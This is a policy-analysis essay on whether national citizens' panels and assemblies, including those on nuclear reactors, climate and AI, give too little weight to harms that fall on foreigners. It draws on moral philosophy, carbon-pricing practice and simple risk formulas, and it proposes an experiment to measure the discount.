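Proxies may get wrong what the absent people want. The British workshops on aid give some reason to worry about this, because participants tended to imagine people in poor countries as passive and needy. A Korean speaking for the Japanese might ask for generous compensation even if people in Japan would rather have a say in where the used fuel is stored. To check for such mistakes, organisers could survey people in western Japan beforehand and give the proxy the results, or let a few residents listen in and correct her. An imperfect proxy is still better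 than none, provided that members don't take her word as the consent of the people she speaks for.

### The second global assembly

The organisers of a second worldwide assembly, on food and climate, acted on some of these criticisms. Its location lottery, held in September 2025, slightly favoured regions threatened by climate change, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. The 105 members, from about 60 countries, met online for 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026. According to the organisers' page, Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, members considered who would gain and lose from each approach, and how to limit the harm. If they did this thoroughly, it was an improvement on 2021, when trade-offs got little attention.

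Members agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85 percent support. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) describes the hardest ones. Members wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable methods instead of output. They also voted to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming. Support for this position moved by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among members from livestock farming communities, who might expect to lose from it.

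A shift of that size, at the expense of some members, is the most encouraging result from either global assembly. But the article is by Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, which convened the project, and he doesn't report the level of support beforehand or compare members with people who didn't take part. Experts told members how much deforestation comes from animal farming, which could have changed minds on a national panel too. And livestock farmers and their opponents live in every country, so we can't tell from the vote whether anyone accepted a loss to their compatriots for the sake of foreigners.

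The organisers want to make such assemblies permanent, and Global Citizens' Assembly's *Where everyone on Earth can take part* lists AI governance among their future subjects. The Citizens' Track on AI, a separate campaign that launched a white paper in July 2026, wants citizens from around the world to deliberate as part of international AI governance. Its supporters also want communities that make decisions about AI to hear from everyone those decisions affect.

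Unlike a national panel, a global assembly usually gives its advice without anyone having promised to act on it. Civil society groups convened the 2021 assembly, and no public authority had agreed to consider its declaration. Brazil, which held the presidency of the 2025 UN climate conference, endorsed the process behind the second assembly, but national governments and the EU still decide farm subsidies. South Korea's president, by contrast, accepted his panel's verdict on the reactors. Foreigners may therefore gain more from a few seats on a panel that a government has agreed to follow, or even from one well-briefed witness before it, than from a majority on a panel that the government can ignore.

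## Is giving compatriots more weight a mistake?

A panel undervalues foreigners only if it gives them less weight than it should. Philosophers disagree about how much weight foreigners should get when a country decides whom to help. They disagree much less about decisions that endanger foreigners, such as a panel's approval of a reactor upwind of another country.

### The case for counting everyone equally

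In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because he can prevent something very bad and will only get his clothes muddy. He thinks the same principle obliges people to help "a Bengali whose name I shall never know", since distance makes no moral difference. This is a form of moral cosmopolitanism, the view that a person's interests count equally whatever their country.

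Most people feel that they owe compatriots more, and the universalism survey found that they favour them almost as much when asked to do what is morally right. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, argues that such feelings prove little, because many people once felt equally sure that they owed more to their own race. He proposes that favouritism is acceptable only if we can justify the practice from a standpoint that counts everyone equally.

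Singer asks whether each kind of partiality can be justified from an impartial point of view. He thinks favouring one's own children can be, because suppressing parental love would cause misery and children do better with loving parents. Some early Israeli kibbutzim raised children communally and frowned on special affection, but mothers sneaked into the nursery at night to hold their own children. Friendship and gratitude can also be justified impartially. Singer thinks favouring compatriots mostly cannot, because money does so much more good in poor countries.

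### The case for owing compatriots more

In *And Who is My Neighbour?*, the political theorist David Miller argues that responsibilities normally come from relationships. If a friend's car breaks down on the way to the airport, you should drive him there, but you wouldn't owe a stranger the same favour. Members of a nation will never meet most of their compatriots, but Miller thinks their shared memories, culture and wish to go on living together are enough to create special duties to one another.

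He explains the pond differently. The child is my responsibility because I am standing there and nobody else is around, whereas a famine victim is one of millions who need help and I am one of millions who could give it. Nationality has nothing to do with it, and he says it would be monstrous to ask whether the child was British before jumping in.

Singer doubts that compatriots have much of a bond in a large, diverse and unequal country. If weak feelings excuse people from helping strangers abroad, they also excuse them from helping strangers at home. Other critics call nationality morally arbitrary, since nobody chooses where to be born. Replying to one such critic's paper, *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller objects that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether membership matters. That is fair, but he still has to explain why a shared national history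 creates duties when a shared skin colour doesn't.

### Special duties as a division of labour

*What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) defends some priority for compatriots without supposing that they matter more. If hundreds of people on a beach all swim out to save one drowning swimmer, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients likewise do better with their own doctor than with a small share of every doctor's time. Goodin thinks states look after their own citizens for the same reason. In his view, everyone has general duties to everyone else, and borders determine which government is responsible for fulfilling those duties to which people.

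Goodin's argument justifies giving compatriots priority only if everyone has a capable protector. Refugees have none, so they become the responsibility of all states together, and some governments have far too few resources to look after their people. Goodin concludes that today it is often, and perhaps ordinarily, wrong to put compatriots first. Singer objects that the efficiency argument has little application in such an unequal world, but he and Goodin reach similar conclusions about aid to the poorest.

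On this view, South Koreans might owe more help to a North Korean displaced by a reactor fire than to a Japanese evacuee, whose government is rich and competent. But even a competent government can't protect its people from a foreign reactor it has no power to stop.

### Failing to help and doing harm

Goodin points out that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens. Under the international law he describes, a government may let a factory's fumes harm its own people, or dam a river to their disadvantage, but it may not do either to people across the border. He also gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Detroit. American law at the time capped what the operator would have to pay after an accident at $560 million, but if the reactor had melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised that cap on damages owed to Canadians.

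Some laws spare foreigners burdens that compatriots must bear. One explanation is that compatriots benefit from one another's sacrifices and can fairly bear some burdens in return, while foreigners get nothing for theirs. Goodin uses these laws as a rough guide to morality. They are imperfect evidence, since governments may have accepted them to protect their territory and not because they thought foreigners had stronger claims.

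Miller reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He thinks the duties we owe to all human beings are mainly duties "not to cause harm", which includes killing or injuring people and destroying the natural environment they depend on for a living. Survey respondents seem to distinguish these duties from others in the same way, at least when doing so requires no sacrifice from them.

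A hypothetical flood illustrates the difference between a duty to help people and a duty not to harm them. An upstream country has pumps that can save either 1,000 of its own homes or 1,500 homes across the border. Opening its floodgate would save another 1,000 of its own homes but flood 1,500 foreign homes that would otherwise stay dry.

| View | Where the pumps go | Open the gate? |
|---|---|---|
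| Everyone counts equally (w = 1) | Across the border | No |
| Foreigners always count for 0.6 | Own homes | Yes |
| Compatriots come first in aid, but not in harm | Own homes | No |

Someone with a w of 0.6 counts 1,500 foreign homes as 900, so she keeps the pumps and opens the gate. No single w fits the person in the last row, because her choice about the pumps requires a w below 0.67 and her choice about the gate requires one above 0.67.

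Now suppose the gate would flood only 500 foreign homes. Someone who counts everyone equally and cares only about the total loss would open it, but someone who follows the rule about rivers would still refuse, at least without the other country's consent. A defender of national ties can therefore protect foreigners more firmly than a cosmopolitan who adds up the losses.

A panel that gives foreigners a weight of 0.6 when it distributes aid is mistaken if Singer is right, but may not be if Miller is. None of Singer, Miller and Goodin supports applying the same discount to a danger the panel creates.

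### Harm compared with what?

People can disagree about whether a policy harms foreigners or only fails to help them. Thomas Pogge, in *Cosmopolitanism*, describes cosmopolitanism as a family of positions, and his own version relies heavily on the duty not to harm. He argues that the global political and economic order harms people in developing countries, so rich countries owe them redress for injustice rather than charity. The philosopher Mathias Risse replies that the same order can plausibly be credited with the great improvements in human well-being over the past 200 years. Whether the order harms poor people depends largely on the comparison, because it could leave them better off than their ancestors but worse off than they would be under a fairer one.

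The reactor raises the same problem. Compared with building nothing, it puts people in Japan in danger. But if South Korea would otherwise burn coal, people in Japan would get dirtier air and a warmer climate instead, and the reactor might be safer for them. A panel needs to see the foreign harm from each option, including not building.

### Does imposing a risk count as harming?

A rule against harm is useless to a panel if it applies only after the disaster. Under such a rule, a South Korean could say that building a reactor does Japan no harm as long as it never catches fire. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) takes a broader view, treating continued high emissions as inflicting serious harm. He says that countries which do nothing to prevent this harm indirectly violate the human rights of people in poorer societies. This is a significant concession from a defender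 of national ties, because nobody can trace the harm to a particular drought victim back to a particular power station.

Emissions are nearly certain to hurt someone, though, while a well-run reactor will probably hurt no one. Suppose that a fire as bad as the average one modelled at Kori 3 has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, and that the reactor runs for 40 years. (The probability is only for illustration.) The expected number of foreigners driven from their homes is then

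9.7 million × 40 × 0.000001 = 388.

It makes more sense to treat a risk as a harm in proportion to its probability, and to require a justification for imposing it on people who haven't agreed, than to forbid all risk or only harm that is certain. Forbidding all risk would stop airlines from flying over foreign cities, while forbidding only certain harm would let a country expose its neighbours to almost anything. Cheaper electricity for someone else is a weak justification. Compensation would strengthen it, and so would the fact that the risk is mutual, since Japan runs reactors too.

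### Who should have a say?

South Korea could also justify the risk by getting the consent of the people who would bear it. The all-affected principle requires something similar, namely that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

The main difficulty is that the organisers would have to know the decision before they could list the people entitled to make it, because the decision determines who is affected. If a panel puts a reactor on the southeast coast, people in Japan bear much of the danger. If it chooses the west coast, more of the danger may fall on China. If it cancels the reactor and the country burns coal instead, the emissions reach everyone.

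A deliberation could include everyone any option might affect, but the coal option alone would bring in the whole world. Somebody also has to choose the options, and that choice affects people too. A weaker version of the principle would give people a say in proportion to what they stand to lose, or require only that someone speak for them. This is more practical, but people who have a spokesperson and no vote may reasonably feel that others have decided for them.

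Miller's plan for climate change avoids having to decide who gets a vote. Countries would first agree on a limit for each nation's emissions, and each nation would then decide how to stay within its limit, ideally through democratic debate. Neighbouring countries could similarly agree on how much risk from reactors may cross a border. A South Korean panel with no foreign members could then choose freely within that limit. This would protect people in Japan only if their government bargained well, and only against dangers covered by the negotiations.

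### What American governments have counted

Governments decide how much weight to give harms abroad whenever they put a price on carbon dioxide. An American agency that wants to limit emissions compares the cost of the limit with the climate damage it would prevent, most of which would occur in other countries. In *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, Dana (2010) cites an estimate that climate change would cost the United States 0.45 percent of its output and the world as a whole 1.88 percent.

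White House guidance from 2003, known as Circular A-4, told agencies to focus on costs and benefits to American citizens. In 2009 two agencies broke with long practice by counting global benefits in a proposed rule on car emissions, as Dana reports. Since then the official price has changed with the president:

| Date | Whose damage counted | Value of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
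| 2010, under Obama | The world's | $21 |
| 2017–2020, under Trump | The United States' | About $1 to $7 |
| 2021, under Biden | The world's | $51 |
| 2023, under Biden | The world's | $190 |

Whether foreigners are counted explains only part of these swings. The $1 figure also gives much less weight to future damage than the $7 figure, while the $190 figure gives it more weight and uses newer research. In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the global estimates and told agencies to go back to the 2003 guidance. In May 2025 the White House told them not to put a price on climate damage at all unless a law required it, which leaves American victims out of the analysis as well as foreign ones.

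When officials treated future damage the same way in both calculations, a tonne did about $7 of damage in the United States and $50 worldwide. For someone with a foreign weight of w, avoiding it is therefore worth

$7 + $43 × w.

The domestic price uses a weight (w) of 0 for harms abroad, and the global price uses a w of 1. Neither matches how much the average citizen seems to care about people in other countries. The way people split money suggested a w of roughly 0.6, which would make the price about $33.

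### Counting citizens' own concern for foreigners

Dana argues that even a purely domestic analysis should include citizens' concern for people abroad. Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to count whatever citizens would pay for, without judging their tastes. If it counts an American's desire for fancy sneakers, it should also count her desire to save people in Bangladesh from a flood. Including that desire in a global analysis could count the same lives twice, once for the people at risk and again for the Americans who care about them. A domestic analysis avoids this problem because it leaves out the value foreigners place on their own lives.

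The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein have suggested that the amounts would be too small to be worth estimating. Dana replies that a small weight can still matter when the numbers are large. One estimate based on foreign aid spending implies that American taxpayers value a foreign life at an eighth of an American one. At that weight, if climate change kills more than eight foreigners for every American, the foreign deaths outweigh the American ones.

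Dana also ran surveys. In one, people read that a heat wave might kill several thousand residents of a city, and said how much they would donate to move the residents to safety. The city was in the United States, Europe, Africa, Asia or Latin America, and about 80 people read each version. Only the Latin American city drew significantly lower pledges than the American one. Dana concludes that Americans value foreign and American lives equally or nearly so, but a comparison between groups of 80 could easily miss a moderate gap. Across this survey and a similar one about floods, the most common pledge was $10 to $50 for an American city and $1 to $10 for most of the foreign ones. He also concludes, much more cautiously, that people valued an American life at no more than 50 times a foreign one. The surveys are better evidence that w is above 0 than that it is close to 1.

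A cosmopolitan could welcome the higher carbon price and still reject the reasoning, because it makes the value of a Bangladeshi's life depend on how much Americans care about it. Dana acknowledges that it would be troubling if an official analysis assigned a lower value to African lives than to European ones, but he answers that the existing practice is hardly better, since it assigns no value to either.

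Dana's argument also gives governments a reason to consult mini-publics. He suspects that Americans' spending understates their concern partly because many don't know what climate change could do to people abroad. Members of a mini-public could learn this before saying what they would pay.

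## Would a national AI panel undervalue a catastrophe that fell mainly on foreigners?

A national AI panel would probably protect foreigners far too little if nobody told its members that people abroad were in danger, and only somewhat too little if somebody did. The main AI panels held since 2023 considered other questions, mostly about jobs, health care, privacy and education. This conclusion is therefore based on what those panels discussed, on surveys, and on calculations of how much risk a panel would accept depending on how much weight it gave to harm to foreigners.

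### What AI panels have discussed

| Place and date | Participants | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, February to April 2024 | 60 citizens | How AI should develop in Europe, and what Europe should focus on for the next five years |
| Ireland, September to December 2024 | 24 citizens | AI in health care |
| United States, October 2025 | 202 people nationwide and 52 in Colorado | Rules for AI that makes decisions about work, health care and housing |
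| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 citizens | AI in general, with members choosing the issues |
| India and the United States, November 2025 | 503 people | How people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them |

The topics put to the Irish and American panels left little room for a disaster abroad. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the Irish jury made 25 recommendations, based on the belief that AI should work alongside humans in health care. The American deliberative poll took its proposals from a Colorado consumer law, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. That law covers software that makes predictions and decisions, such as who gets a flat, and not the general-purpose systems that worry people who fear a catastrophe.

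The Belgian panel said much more about the rest of the world. Its report, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published in 2024 as *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, has nine key messages, and one of them is a call for global agreements on AI. Members wanted these to cover the use of AI in armed conflict, its effect on the climate, and the gap between people with and without access to it. They also recognized that global agreements might slow European AI to the advantage of other powers, so they asked for a balance between spreading European values and keeping up a rapid pace, without saying how much speed they would give up.

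On cyberattacks, the members pictured Europeans as the victims and asked EU countries to work together to protect their own citizens. That is understandable, because Belgium imports most of its AI, and members complained that a few mostly non-European companies decide how the technology develops. Their position was more like that of the Japanese downwind of a Korean reactor than that of the Koreans. Americans and Chinese are on the exporting side, and the American panel spent its time on consumer rights.

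The Swiss assembly is better evidence of what members raise unprompted, because they chose their own issues. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they picked the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human creations, and responsible use. None of their 20 proposals concerns harm to people abroad. The closest is a call for a federal AI office whose strategy would respect human rights and Swiss values such as humanitarianism and peace. Members also wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, which could protect foreigners if the limits applied to exports.

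This silence is only weak evidence of indifference. Switzerland builds few of the most powerful systems, and a short list of proposals can omit much of what people said over four days. But the Swiss public was already familiar with the idea of catastrophe. In a survey of 734 residents before the assembly, 63 percent were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

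Companies have consulted the public too. Meta held a forum on chatbots, which Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) examined in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Meta later joined other firms in a forum on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the questions about use and value. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute (2026) reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were warier of medical and financial ones. Indians and Americans both took part, which was a good opportunity to ask what each country's AI might do to the other, but the guiding questions were about users. An earlier exercise by CIP (2023), an organisation that gathers public input on AI, did ask about risk. People wanted regulation, and worried about misuse and about relying on technology that nobody understands.

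A national group can make rules for foreigners without anyone intending it. In one consultation, described in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), the AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI system. Anthropic later used one of the resulting clauses to train a model it released. People in many countries use the company's models, but only Americans had a say in that clause.

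The next panels may be no broader. The broadcaster RTÉ reported that an Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in December 2025, and the committee did so again in June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice-chair, who wants the assembly to consider "how the country should deal with this transformation". In Edinburgh, 99 people with a stake in AI met for a day and addressed their advice to the Scottish and UK governments, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

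### What the wider public wants

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Slower development could protect foreigners even if they were all thinking only of Americans when they answered.

Survey results seem to differ on whether people want international control. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts who should manage risks from advanced AI. More than half of each group chose treaties, intergovernmental bodies or non-governmental organisations. In the Swiss survey, 7 percent gave the main responsibility to international organisations, while 31 percent gave it to the Swiss government.

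Much of that gap comes from how the researchers grouped the answers. Another 17 percent of the Swiss chose independent bodies such as NGOs and expert committees, and 8 percent chose the EU. Including these brings the total to 32 percent, or about 44 percent of those who had an opinion. On AI, the Swiss also trust their own authorities more than they trust the UN or the EU, so they may prefer national control because they expect it to work better.

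People could also want a treaty however much or little weight they give to harms to foreigners. Even an American who cares only about Americans has good reason to want rules that bind China.

Other research suggests that people will find it hard to pay attention to distant victims. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of human extinction have failed to mobilise people for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the warnings and their own lives. A disaster that killed people in another country would be even harder to connect to their own lives. But a panel is a better audience than the general public, because its members have agreed to spend days on the subject.

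### How much risk would a panel accept?

Suppose a country has to decide whether a company may release an AI system. The benefit at home is worth as much as saving B lives, p is the chance of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would kill H people at home and F people abroad. A panel that adds up the weighted losses approves the system if

B > p × (H + w × F).

The highest chance of catastrophe it will accept is therefore

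B / (H + w × F).

Take a benefit worth 1,000 lives and a catastrophe that would kill 10,000 people at home and 990,000 abroad. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The panel's limit depends on its foreign weight as follows:

| Foreign weight (w) | Highest chance of catastrophe accepted | Expected deaths worldwide at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 percent | 1,700 |
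| 0.5 | 0.2 percent | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 percent | 9,200 |
| 0 | 10 percent | 100,000 |

A panel with a w of 0 accepts 100 times as much risk as one with a w of 1, because compatriots make up a hundredth of the victims. In general, ignoring foreigners multiplies the risk a panel will accept by one over the home share of the harm. A mild discount has a much smaller effect:

| Disaster | Share of harm at home | Accepted risk if w = 0.6, compared with w = 1 | Accepted risk if w = 0, compared with w = 1 |
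|---|---|---|---|
| Average fire at Kori 3 | 36 percent | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Worldwide disaster, American panel | 4 percent | 1.6 times | 25 times |
| Worldwide disaster, South Korean panel | 0.6 percent | 1.7 times | about 160 times |

The last two rows assume that a worldwide disaster hits each country in proportion to its population. A panel with a foreign weight of w accepts at most 1/w times as much risk as an impartial one, however small the home share. At 0.6, roughly the average when people split money, that limit is 1.7. Experts could easily disagree about p by a larger factor. So for AI, whether members think about foreigners at all matters more than whether they value a foreigner at 0.6 or 1.

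By the same arithmetic, a member who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent should approve the system only if her weight w is below about 0.19. In the universalism survey, half of the decisions split the money evenly, so a panel that treated deaths as the respondents treated money would probably reject the system. But if most members never thought about people abroad, the panel would approve it, even if every member would have given foreigners full weight when reminded of them.

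### What the formula leaves out

Rights are the most serious omission. Someone who thinks a country has no right to endanger foreigners without their consent would reject some systems that a panel with a w of 1 would approve.

When experts disagree about p, a panel member's choice of which experts to believe can work like a discount on harm to foreigners. Suppose half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 percent and the other half at 1 percent. The average is about 0.5 percent, five times the limit for a panel that counts everyone equally. But a member who wants the benefits can side with the optimists, whose estimate is a tenth of the limit, and sincerely believe that she has treated foreigners fairly. A survey question about how much she values foreigners wouldn't detect this.

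This matters because members of AI panels have tended to leave reassured. In Belgium, average agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Members of the Swiss assembly also came to view AI more favourably. A panel that comes to think a disaster is half as likely will accept twice as much danger to everyone, which is about the effect of a w of 0.5 in the example. The members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated. But the Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, and the main expert at the Swiss assembly came from the AI centre that organised it, so members of both may not have heard enough about the dangers.

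Foreigners may also benefit from the system. If G is the benefit abroad, the panel approves when

B + w × G > p × (H + w × F).

In the example, people at home suffer 1 percent of the harm. If they also receive 1 percent of the benefit, G is 99,000, and the highest acceptable chance is 10 percent whatever w is. The foreign weight matters only when foreigners get a different share of the benefits than of the harm. If foreigners would get most of the benefits and little of the harm, as with a system that designs malaria drugs, a parochial panel would be too cautious.

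Finally, refusing one system may not prevent the disaster. If another country would release something similar, p should be only the risk that approval adds. Suppose the risk is 1 percent if the panel approves and 0.95 percent if it refuses. Approval adds 0.05 percentage points, so even a panel with a w of 1 should approve. The panel needs to know how strong the evidence about the other country is, because people can use the same claim to justify almost anything.

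### Where would the victims live?

Even people who care only about their own country have reason to guard against a disaster that could kill everyone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments take no extra precautions. These capabilities include designing weapons, deceiving people and spreading copies of itself. A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the figure is not the chance of a million deaths.

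An engineered disease or an AI system that escaped control could cross any border. If the worst case is that everyone dies, and the benefit is again 1,000 lives at home, a South Korean panel with a w of 0 would still count 52 million Korean deaths. It should accept a chance of catastrophe no higher than about 1 in 52,000. With a w of 1, the limit would be about 1 in 8 million. These limits are far apart, but the panel's decision may be the same under both. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. If a single system contributed even a five-hundredth of that risk, or about 1 in 17,000, a panel that cared only about Koreans should refuse it.

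If the benefit were larger, the weight given to foreigners would matter again. If a system would save 100,000 Koreans, the selfish panel would accept up to about a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, so it would approve some systems that an impartial panel would reject. But foreigners would probably share in a benefit that large, which would also raise the risk the impartial panel would accept.

The weight a panel gives to foreigners matters most when the harm stays abroad. Saeri and colleagues' experts also listed weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks, and thought the chance of a catastrophe from them would exceed 10 percent even with practical precautions. An AI system that finds flaws in software could help attackers everywhere. Countries with strong defences might repair their hospitals, banks and power grids within days, while those with few specialists might need months.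 Most of the deaths would then occur in weakly defended states, although this is a supposition.

Suppose such an attack killed 500 people in the country that approved the system and 999,500 elsewhere. A panel with a w of 0 would approve the system even if the attack were certain, since 500 deaths are fewer than the 1,000 lives gained. A panel with a w of 0.1 would accept up to about a 1 percent chance of the attack, and a panel with a w of 1 would accept up to 0.1 percent.

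Autonomous weapons could produce a similar pattern, since the country that deploys them may fight its wars abroad. The Belgian members wanted humans to keep ultimate responsibility in war, and thought AI might help armies hit targets more accurately and avoid collateral damage. Many of the civilians spared would presumably be foreign.

Some harm that begins abroad would spread to the panel's own country. The experts considered finance one of the most vulnerable sectors, and an attack on one country's banks could spread to other countries that lend to it. A panel briefed on these connections might protect foreigners for the sake of its own country's economy. That protection would be weakest for poor countries with few financial ties, which may also have the weakest defences.

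### Why a panel might neglect them

The Swiss had an open agenda and still left people abroad out of their proposals, which supports the expectation that a panel would neglect foreigners. American or Chinese members would be under more pressure to think nationally. Hendrix reports that President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI, wins". A panel that hears this from its own government may come to see foreigners mainly as rivals and imagine an enormous benefit from going first.

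Modest errors can also multiply. Suppose a member has a w of 0.6 but reacts to 990,000 deaths as she would to 99,000, because her concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. She then counts the foreign deaths as 59,400 and will accept a 1.4 percent chance of catastrophe, 14 times the impartial limit. If she also believes the more optimistic experts, the real risk she accepts is higher still. Nobody in the room is likely to correct her, because everyone there comes from the same country and many members think their job is to judge for it.

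Supporters of panels have a good argument that citizens' values would not lead them to discount harm to foreigners heavily. Most people say that harm to a foreigner is as bad as harm to a compatriot, and philosophers who defend special duties to compatriots still object to endangering foreigners. German citizens backed a law to stop their own companies from profiting from dangerous work abroad, though they voted without seeing its cost. Even if a panel gave foreigners only the weight that people give them when splitting money, the risk it accepted would less than double.

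Citizens may also make up for giving foreigners a low weight by fearing AI more than experts do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that American voters rated a wide range of AI disasters as both more likely and more damaging than experts did. A panel with a w of 0.6 that overestimated the danger by two-thirds would accept about as much real risk as an impartial panel with accurate beliefs. But the two errors would cancel only by luck, and they might stop cancelling if a briefing corrected the overestimate without discussing foreigners. Nor would this protect people from a disaster that members had never considered.

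Panel members' values affect the vote only after somebody has made the foreign harm part of the question. Ovadya and colleagues define a panel by its remit and its constituent population, the public it represents. In the weakest kind of arrangement, a government or company consults citizens when it likes, chooses the remit itself, and interprets the answer as it wishes. A ministry that asks how AI can benefit the country has largely decided how much attention foreigners will get, so it is mainly at fault if the panel then neglects them.

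The wording of a panel's question can exclude foreigners without anyone noticing. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are especially good at judging what a society values and "how much risk it is prepared to bear". That is a sensible question when the society bears the risk itself, but when people elsewhere bear it, members need to ask how much risk their society may impose.

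The remit is the most convincing of these explanations for what AI panels have said so far, because the Belgian members discussed Europe at length when the organisers asked about it. The Swiss case suggests that the remit has to mention foreigners explicitly, because leaving members free to bring them up isn't enough. But even a good remit won't help if members learn where the victims live and still decide that a citizen's job is to put compatriots first.

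### Compared with ministers, regulators and companies

A panel doesn't have to be impartial to be an improvement. It has to do better than whoever would decide otherwise.

Ministers depend on the votes of compatriots, but foreign governments can complain to them, offer them something in return or retaliate. This gives ministers reasons to consider foreign citizens that panel members don't have. At the UN in September 2026, some world leaders called for reining in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from AI, welcomed these calls and said that practical solutions are needed. The American government, whose decision would matter most, has refused to slow down, despite the majorities in Hendrix's polls.

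That refusal has a structural reason. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that Washington and Beijing each fear that slowing down first would give the other an advantage. They compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only when he stops trusting the others. Landemore and Tang therefore want independent checks on AI companies and a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and belongs to no company or government. A national panel would struggle to fill that role, because if an American panel recommended a slowdown, Beijing might not trust the American government to follow it.

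Regulators follow the law, which may require them to leave out harm to foreigners. American officials have at different times given foreign climate damage a weight of 1, a weight of 0, or no consideration. A panel with an average w of 0.6 would be less fair than a rule with a weight of 1, but far better than the other two approaches. A panel's views also change less abruptly than regulators' rules when a new president takes office, unless the president changes the panel's remit.

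A company with customers in a hundred countries may care little about people's nationality. It has reason to consider those who buy its products, sue it or persuade their governments to ban it, but it could give very little weight to someone in a poor country who does none of these things. Landemore and Tang also point out that the companies' outside evaluators judge their systems against risk limits the companies set themselves. In the example, a firm could set its limit at 1 percent, pass every test, and still impose ten times the risk that an impartial panel would allow.

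Panel members have one advantage over all three. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a mismatch that gives the people in charge the wrong incentives. Citizens chosen by lot belong to the vulnerable group, and most of them don't profit much from a risky release. The public abroad is in the same position, though it doesn't face the same degree of danger.

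So a well-briefed panel would probably protect foreigners better than a company facing its rivals or a minister who believes she is in a race, but it could easily do worse than a regulator with a legal duty to count harm in every country. Governments could also combine the panel and the regulator. Xiyue suggests that assemblies set limits in advance and leave technical diagnosis to specialists. A panel could therefore decide the highest acceptable risk to people in other countries, and a regulator could check each system against that limit.

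### A test with victims in different places

Researchers could measure the discount by asking panels to judge the same AI system and changing only where its victims would live. The system would always bring the same benefit at home and carry the same chance of killing 100,000 people. Some members would be told that the victims would all live in their own country, and others that they would all live in a foreign one. The home version should place the victims in a distant region where no member lives, because members might otherwise reject the risk out of fear for themselves and their families.

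Instead of only voting yes or no, each member would state the highest chance of disaster at which she would still approve the system. If she follows the formula, her limit is B / 100,000 when the victims are compatriots and B / (w × 100,000) when they are foreigners. Dividing one by the other gives

w = limit for compatriots / limit for foreigners.

If the typical limit is 0.1 percent for compatriots and 0.25 percent for foreigners, w is 0.4. Researchers don't need to know how many lives members think the benefit is worth, because its value cancels out.

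Asking before and after the discussion would separate changes in members' caution about AI from changes in w, whereas a vote would mix them together. If both limits halve, the members have become more cautious about AI, but w is still 0.4. If the limit for foreigners falls to 0.125 percent and the limit for compatriots stays at 0.1 percent, w has doubled to 0.8. Each member should see only one version until the final questionnaire, because people who see both may equalise their answers to look fair. A control group should answer the same questions without deliberating.

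Members of a small group influence one another, so researchers should assign whole groups to a version and keep the groups for the two versions apart. A study with groups of ten would need about 560 people for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 40 percent approval, assuming a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same group. The total of 1,120 is more than twice the size of the Dallas poll. Researchers could reach that number by running the groups online or spreading them over several panels with the same briefing.

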